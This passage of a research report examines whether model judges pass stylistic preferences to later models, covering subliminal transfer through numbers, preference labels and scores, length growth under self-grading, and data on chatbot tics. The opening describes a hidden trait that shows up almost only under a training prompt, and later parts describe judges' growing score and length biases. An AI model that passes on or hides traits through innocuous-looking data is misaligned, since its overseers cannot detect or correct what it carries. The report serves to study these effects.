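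Nief and colleagues also found that the preference can depend on the prompt, in an extreme case appearing almost only under the instruction used in training. They trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using an instruction that said Qwen was ChatGPT. The trained model mentioned wolves in up to 98 percent of its answers about animals under that instruction, but in only about 1 percent under Qwen's usual one.

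### Preferences hidden in grades

A judge passes on only its verdicts, whereas a teacher that writes numbers is still passing on text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge can shift a student's behaviour only by choosing between two answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the claim to a judge's scores.

Another method shows how choices can carry a trait that no single answer reveals. It starts with an existing set of preference pairs and an instruction s, such as one to love owls. For each pair, a teacher model computes

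[log P(winner | s) − log P(loser | s)] − [log P(winner) − log P(loser)]

Researchers score each preference pair by how much an instruction to show a chosen trait shifts the teacher toward the winning answer, then train a student with DPO on the highest-scoring pairs. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the teacher was a small OLMo 2 model, and the selected pairs strengthened the trait even in students from unrelated families, including Llama and Qwen. A shared base model seems to matter less here than it does when the training data consists of numbers. But the researchers picked the pairs that best fitted the trait, and an ordinary judge with a mild preference would leave a much fainter pattern.

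Feng and colleagues found that this transfer was stronger with a larger β, which keeps the student closer to its starting point. They saw none with a small β, whereas in the list example a small β let the habit grow faster. They suggest that a tightly constrained student can't fit every pair separately, so it adopts a simple change that accounts for many pairs at once, such as a preference for owls. If so, a large β could limit a visible habit but help a hidden one pass to the student.

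A teacher can also grade every word a student writes. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and learn from the probabilities a teacher gave to each possible next word, much as DeepSeek-V4 learns from its teachers. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer was fairly direct, because the teacher gave animal names a higher probability even where the text had no animals. When the researchers excluded those names from one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost nothing passed from the smaller model to the larger.

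All of these studies measured what the student said about animals or other traits, not what it would reward as a judge.

### How well judges handle newer models

How far preferences can shift also depends on how often developers replace their judges. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on pairs of answers from either older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B or newer, stronger ones such as Gemma 3 12B. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. A verdict counted as right only if the judge chose the correct answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second. The table shows how judges trained with DPO performed on mathematics problems they hadn't seen.

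| Judge | Trained on older, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 39.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% | 66.3% |

Judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, but this may be because newer models' mistakes are harder to spot. The same three models also did about 3 to 5 points worse on the newer answers before any judge training. Comparing judges on the same answers is a better test of whether the older judges had become outdated. On newer answers, judges trained on newer material beat those trained on older material by 4 to 7 points. Training on newer material caused little loss on older answers, where two of the three newer judges slightly outperformed the older ones.

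Singh and colleagues also tried updating an old judge with newer answers, and concluded that this removed most of the need to train a new one. On unseen problems, however, the updated Llama judge recovered only about half of the gap, and the other two barely improved. A judge that developers update instead of replacing may therefore keep much of its earlier behaviour.

The study deliberately excluded style by drawing both answers in a pair from the same model and instructing the judge to ignore length and formatting. It therefore can't show whether a judge's stylistic preferences become outdated in the same way. In these tests, keeping an old judge to hold preferences steady would have lowered accuracy on newer answers by 4 to 7 points. That gives developers a practical reason to keep retraining judges on the latest model's answers, which ties each judge more closely to the generation it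 grades.

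## Which stylistic habits have grown and which have faded

Released models don't consistently show the same habits growing with each release, which is what we would expect if every judge passed its preferences on to its successor. Some habits that readers associated with chatbots in 2024 have almost disappeared, others have appeared since, and at least one rose and then fell within the same family of models. Researchers have tracked answer length for longer than any other habit, including while a model graded the answers that trained its successor.

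### Length when a model grades itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had each model grade the answers used to train the next, a step that most experiments on compounding leave out. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters on human-written answers and examples of grading. The first model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, and DPO on these pairs produced the second model. The second model then wrote and graded the answers used to train the third.

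| Model | Grader of its preference pairs | Average length in characters | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 1,092 | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| Second | First model | 1,552 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| Third | Second model | 2,552 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

Answer length grew by 42 percent in the first self-graded round and by 64 percent in the second. The compounding view predicts this acceleration, but the second round also used more preference pairs (6,942, against 3,964 in the first), and the extra training could explain the larger increase. Some of the extra length may also have been useful. When the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, the later models had a larger advantage over the baseline. The last column shows that the judge came to agree slightly more with people, but not whether its preference for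 long answers changed.

A fixed judge can also make answers grow longer. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes repeated DPO in which an outside reward model, Starling-RM-34B, scores the answers. Without a length penalty, the answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round. So the growth that Yuan and colleagues saw doesn't establish that the judge's preference became stronger, because a constant preference applied to each new model would be enough to cause it.

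Self-grading can take a purer form. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model whose reward for an answer is the log-probability the model itself gives to that answer. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the best possible model gives

new(y) ∝ old(y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β at 1, every round squares the probabilities. If the model chooses between two otherwise identical answers 60 to 40, the split becomes 69 to 31 after one round, 84 to 16 after two and 96 to 4 after three. This judge would exaggerate whatever the model already did most. But it can't explain longer answers, because the reward favours short ones: each extra word lowers the probability of the whole answer. The judge in Yuan and colleagues' experiment read an answer and wrote out a score, so it could have favoured longer answers.

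### Holding length down

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes this "length explosion" to the judge's length bias and describes a simple remedy. Developers treat all the answers with scores near the top as equally good and pick the shortest as the winner, even if another scored higher. For the loser, they pick the longest of the answers near the bottom. A setting called ρ (rho) defines "near". If scores run from 3 to 5, every answer above 4.8 is a potential winner when ρ is 0.1, and every answer above 4.2 is when ρ is 0.4.

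The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for four rounds this way. Its average response length stayed between 1,949 and 2,064 characters, compared with 1,943 at the start. When they switched off the length control for the fourth round only, the average reached 2,212, so the judge still favoured length after three controlled rounds and the control was still needed. A weaker setting of 0.3 in that round gave 2,127 characters, so the control also needed tuning.

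The same experiment also trained the judge, in the first two rounds only, by having the model compare pairs of its own judgments and learn from the ones it preferred. The judge's biases grew. At first, the model preferred the judgment with the higher score 63 percent of the time, and after one round of training it did so 98 percent of the time. The average score it gave to a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. It also became much more likely to pick whichever judgment it read first. These biases concern scores and position, and nobody ran the same test for style, but they show that a preference can strengthen quickly when a model learns from evaluating its own judgments.

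### How leaderboards correct for length

Developers also changed how they measure success. In AlpacaEval 2, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. A judge that likes long answers inflates the win rate of a wordy model. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) therefore uses a second measure as well, the length-controlled win rate. It comes from a regression on the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is

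log-odds of a win = quality + c × (difference in length)

Here c measures how strongly the judge favors longer answers. Setting the length difference to zero gives the estimated win rate for answers of equal length. If a model wins 60 percent of its comparisons, its log-odds of winning are 0.41. If the length term accounts for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of 53 percent.

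Correcting win rates for length can reverse a ranking. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports two versions of the same self-graded model after a fourth round. The version without length control averaged 2,063 characters and won 36.1 percent of comparisons, while the version with strong length control averaged 1,806 characters and won 32.0 percent. After correction, the version with shorter answers led by 35.8 percent to 34.7. In the experiment with Starling-RM-34B, the model whose answers were three times as long as GPT-4's had a corrected win rate of 12 percent, far below its raw win rate.

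LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, uses a similar method called style control. To correct for human voters' stylistic preferences, it adds terms to the site's Bradley-Terry rating model for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages.

Neither correction can distinguish useful length from padding. They also change only the score, so they discourage long answers only where developers choose models by the corrected score. And they cover only the features someone thought to include, so neither would correct for a judge's preference for a particular turn of phrase.

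*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that even the length-controlled win rate fell in the third round of self-grading, both for the paper's own method and for a model acting as its own judge.

### Length in more recent models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives the cleanest evidence that a judge's labels lengthen answers. It labelled the same set of answers twice, once with a rule that always marked the larger model's answer as better, as in the Olmo 3 data, and once with GPT-4o. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the model trained on the rule's labels. Both had the same answers available for training, so the labels must have caused the difference, although GPT-4o may sometimes have chosen a longer answer because it was better.

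Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) incidentally produced useful data on released models in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. To study a phrase, they had models write research papers of about 6,400 words from real titles and abstracts, then revise them after a critical review by GPT-4o. The table gives average lengths for papers based on titles from 2019.

| Model | First draft, in words | After revision |
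|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,473 | 1,342 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8,453 | 8,992 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5,861 | 5,804 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3,708 | 4,705 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8,246 | 10,346 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,514 | 9,021 |

The OpenAI models' papers went from less than a quarter of the requested length to a third over it, and then to 8 percent under it, so length did not grow steadily. The comparison is also a weak test of stylistic preference, because GPT-4o's short papers probably reflect difficulty in sustaining a long text. Padding would be easier to detect in everyday answers with no requested length.

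The same experiment included Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, at successive stages of its training. Its papers averaged 1,296 words after fine-tuning, 1,551 after DPO and 1,658 after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o had labelled the preference data used for DPO, so length rose at the stage that introduced a model judge's verdicts. The samples are small, at 45 papers per stage.

Only some of the judges in Soumik's test rewarded filler, so the effect on length now depends on which judge a developer picks. More of the judges favored markdown, but no comparable counts of headings and lists across recent releases exist to show whether their use has grown. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, reviewed eight developers' models up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in general for the newest models.

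### The famous words fade

Words such as "delve" and "intricate" became the best-known signs of chatbot writing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises research in which neither the models' architecture nor their training data explained the overuse. The research suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback was the cause, and a follow-up study on a Llama model added evidence for this. In this case, the overuse probably began with people's choices, though Wu and colleagues add that a small experiment with human raters did not settle the exact mechanism.

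These words have since become less common. The largest comparison is *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), from the digital marketing agency Graphite, which has published its data for download. It covers 10,000 human articles and 90,000 articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. Graphite counts a word, phrase or pattern as a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as the human writers, which is roughly what this report calls a tic. The average strength of 11 well-known tells, which Graphite tracked separately, fell by 21 to 50 percent across the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship in September 2026, used well-known tells 29 percent less often than people did, and em dashes 88 percent less often.

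Yet Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its overall word choice was slightly further from human writing. Many of its tells were new. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Of the tells found in either model, 45 percent appeared in both.

That last figure makes the turnover look larger than it was. If each model has about 3,700 tells and 45 percent of the combined list is common to both, the two models share about 2,300, so more than 60 percent of Astra's tells were already present in Sol. Some of the rest will be phrases that rose from just below twice the human rate to just above it. Most habits lasted from one model to the next, but the ones readers had learned to spot did not.

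Claude changed differently, with fewer tells in each successive version measured. Graphite counted 3,746 in Claude Opus 4, 3,059 in Opus 4.6 and 2,666 in Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026), published by VentureBeat, reports a later update with a count of 2,548 for Opus 5.5. Em dashes fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words in Opus 5 to 0.015 in Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5's overall word choice was also 19 percent closer to the human sample.

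Claude also picked up new phrases. Opus 5.5 wrote "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often, while "is genuinely" almost disappeared. Still, Claude's list of tells got about a third shorter between Opus 4 and Opus 5.5. OpenAI's last two models replaced some old habits with about as many new ones, whereas Anthropic's last four lost more habits than they gained.

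### "Rather than" and its relatives

Corrective framing, which defines a thing by what it isn't, is the habit with the best evidence of growth. Druck found that Astra used phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as human writers did.

Zamaraeva and colleagues tested this on research papers about language processing. "Rather than" appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in papers from 2026, a sevenfold rise. "Instead of" and "as opposed to" became less common, but only slightly in absolute terms. Combined use of the three phrases still more than tripled, so "rather than" didn't just replace the other two. The next table shows uses per 1,000 words in the papers that models wrote from 2019 titles.

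| Writer | "Rather than", first draft | "Rather than", revised | "X, not Y", first draft | "X, not Y", revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human authors | 0.11 | | 0.04 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 1.98 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.84 | 1.23 | 1.77 |

GPT-4o used "rather than" no more often than people did, so the habit appeared in OpenAI's models after 2024. In GPT-6 Sol's revisions, "rather than" declined slightly while "X, not Y" increased by more, which suggests that one form can replace another. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also used "rather than" in nearly every paper, though at lower rates than the two newer GPT models.

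The researchers then looked for a judge's influence in four public sets of preference data. After accounting for length, containing "rather than" multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.37 and 1.24 in the two sets labelled by people, 1.09 in the set labelled by GPT-4o, and 0.99 in the set labelled by GPT-4. As reward bonuses, these are about 0.31, 0.22, 0.09 and zero. Human raters liked the phrase more than the model judges did, so replacing a model judge with people might increase its use.

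Four open reward models also favored the "rather than" clause. The researchers took 424 sentences from real papers and replaced the clause with an equally long one that made no contrast, and the models scored the original higher in 67 to 71 percent of cases. For three of the four models, the clause raised the score even more in sentences that had annoyed one of the study's two annotators. A rater who sees a single answer may read the contrast as careful, whereas the irritation comes from seeing it eight times in one paper.

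None of this shows that the preference caused the habit. Tülu 3 trained on the preference data in which GPT-4o slightly favoured "rather than", but its use of the phrase didn't increase during DPO or reinforcement learning. A bonus of 0.09 over one round may be too small to detect in 91 short papers per stage. Other pressures could also contribute. When researchers added an instruction about honesty to the prompt, older models' odds of using "rather than" rose by 15 percent.

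Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, found stronger signs of a training effect for the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a human reference. Of 307 model uses, only 1.3 percent were wrong, but 53 percent were unnecessary because nothing in the context had suggested X or the answer had already ruled it out. A third of the 33 human uses were also unnecessary.

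In a test with edited answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both tended to prefer an answer that said "not X, but Y" over one that stated only Y, even when nothing called for the correction. The preference was clear for Claude and slight for GPT, and neither was stronger when the context did call for it. Three of five reward models also favoured "not X, but Y" over "Y, not X" in most cases where the correction was unnecessary, while a fourth preferred the reverse order. The view that this habit compounds across model generations requires judges that reward the construction whether or not it is needed.

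The construction also became more common during training. Its use rose from the base model to the fine-tuned one in all five open families that Peng and colleagues examined, and rose again after DPO in the two families with a DPO version, including Tülu 3. That seems to conflict with the English result for Tülu 3, though the languages, phrases and tasks all differ. The open base models almost never used the construction, and ten of the 12 versions used it at most about half as often as people. The researchers note that only controlled retraining could identify the cause.

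*One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) describes a third study, a July preprint by Federico Boggia on dramatic self-corrections, such as replacing "a course" with "a journey". Models overused them in some genres and underused them in others. Boggia suspects that promotional web text and raters who reward punchy phrasing encourage the habit, but he tested neither explanation. His detector, which he first validated on 206 short Italian passages, caught 52 percent of genuine cases, and only 45 percent of the cases it flagged were genuine. With errors that large, a difference between human and model text could come from the detector, so the study suggests that genre matters but doesn't reliably measure its effect.

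### Mannered prose and compressed prose

Graphite also measured "mannered prose", Anthropic's term for writing that uses metaphor and flourish instead of direct statement. Claude's score rose 19 percent from Opus 4 to Opus 5, reaching 16.75, then fell 37 percent to 10.57 in Opus 5.5. Human writers scored 6.65 and Astra scored 7.91. If the two versions of the study are comparable, Opus 4 scored about 14, so the drop in Opus 5.5 was larger than the earlier rise.

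Claude Opus 5 scored the articles on 1,000 of the topics. It rated its own articles high on mannered prose, so it could identify the habit when asked, even though it wrote that way by default. Developers could therefore ask a judge to penalise a habit that the judge itself has. The scores don't show whether Opus 5 would have rewarded such prose when choosing the better answer.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, provide an independent check using measures from reading research. They counted constructions that slow readers down, such as long strings of nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and clauses that omit an optional "that". All nine frontier and near-frontier models used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one.

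To separate wording from content, the researchers translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back. The content stayed roughly the same, but most of the difficult constructions became less common. Translation's tendency to flatten any text is a less likely explanation for this drop, because text from older Llama models and the Olmo base model changed little. Within the Olmo family, the drop grew from the base model to the question-answering model to the reasoning model. Opus 5.5 scored below Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, which supports Graphite's finding that Anthropic's model became plainer.

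Clark and colleagues propose a cause of the compressed style that doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. Reasoning models are rewarded for correct answers, often under a length limit, and dense wording saves space. To test this, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured data into sentences, with a penalty for each extra token. When trained without a penalty for drifting from the original model, it almost always dropped the optional "that", even in constructions it hadn't seen in training. The habit carried over to only one of four less closely related constructions, so a length penalty may explain part of the compressed style but leave much of it unexplained.

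In one of their control experiments, with no penalty for length or drifting, the model's preference for the short form ended anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, depending on the random seed. A run could end up using just one form even though both earned the same reward. A strong habit can therefore arise without any judge favoring it, just as names disappeared by chance from human chains.

### The habits side by side

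| Habit | Direction | Likely cause | Has anyone shown a judge's role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length under repeated self-grading | Up 2.3 times in two rounds | Judge's liking for long answers | Largely. Changing only the labels also changed length |
| Length in released models | No steady direction | Better long-form writing, length penalties, choice of judge | No |
| Headings, lists and bold type | No comparable series | Judges' liking for markdown | Only the preference |
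| "Delve" and other famous words | Up, then down | Human feedback, then probably deliberate removal | No |
| Em dashes | Sharply down in Opus 5.5, and below the human rate in Astra | Probably deliberate removal | No |
| "Rather than" in English | Up since GPT-4o | Human and model preferences, perhaps training for honesty | Only the preference |
| "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin | Above human use, and up during open models' training | Fine-tuning and preference data | The preference, plus a correlation with training |
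| Mannered prose in Claude | Up 19%, then down 37% | Unknown for the rise, perhaps work on clarity for the fall | No |
| Compressed constructions | Above human use, but down in Opus 5.5 | Rewards for correct answers, length penalties | No. A small experiment supports the length penalty |

Length is the only habit in the table for which an experiment links a judge's verdicts to a change in the next model's writing. The goblins in OpenAI's models' writing would be a second case if the company had said what computed the reward.

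### Other explanations for the changes

Developers fix habits that users complain about. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI published a note in September 2026 about stock terminology and awkward phrasing in its newer models, and Anthropic addressed complaints about jargon and opaque wording on its release page for Opus 5.5. Druck told Franzen that developers probably have tests for particular tells, but said he was guessing. If he is right, the decline of a well-known habit shows only that someone worked on it. The judge may still rate the habit as highly as before, and the habit could return once developers stop suppressing it.

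The best-known habits might have faded somewhat even if nobody had intervened. Readers compiled the list of tells from the worst excesses of earlier models. A new model that differs from those models for any reason will probably overuse the listed words less, and its own excesses won't be on the list yet. A fair count therefore requires a new search of each model's writing, as Graphite did for its full list of tells. Gruber (2026) quotes a study by *The Economist* that took a similar approach, comparing the magazine's own articles with versions by four companies' models.

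Even a fresh search misses features it wasn't designed to find. Graphite's method finds words, short phrases and patterns with a gap in them, but it wouldn't detect that every article had the same number of sections or ended on the same kind of thought. Graphite also generated its articles from one fixed prompt, while most people use these models in conversation.

The training data has changed too. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* shows, across 490,000 English-language web pages, that AI-favoured vocabulary has become more common since the release of ChatGPT. A model trained on recent web text can therefore pick up an older model's phrases even if no model judges its output. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes the same words spreading into podcasts and academic talks, so people who have adopted them will have written some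 of that web text.

The human baseline has also moved. GPT-6 Sol used "rather than" 18 times as often as the 2019 papers it imitated, but only about twice as often as the 2026 papers. Much of the difference comes from the 2026 papers themselves, many of which were probably written with a model's help. If researchers keep updating their human samples, a model's habit can seem to fade just because people have started using it more.

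Model names are also an unreliable guide. Wu and colleagues note that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a version that repeated itself less, and kept the name. Two studies that tested the model under that name a week apart could get different results for that reason alone.

The most serious gap is still that the judges of Opus 5.5's training answers are undisclosed, and the published measurements can't be used to infer which judges were used. If Opus 5 graded the answers, the drop in mannered prose would be good evidence that a judge doesn't necessarily pass on its own style. If people or an unrelated model graded them, the drop would not be evidence either way.
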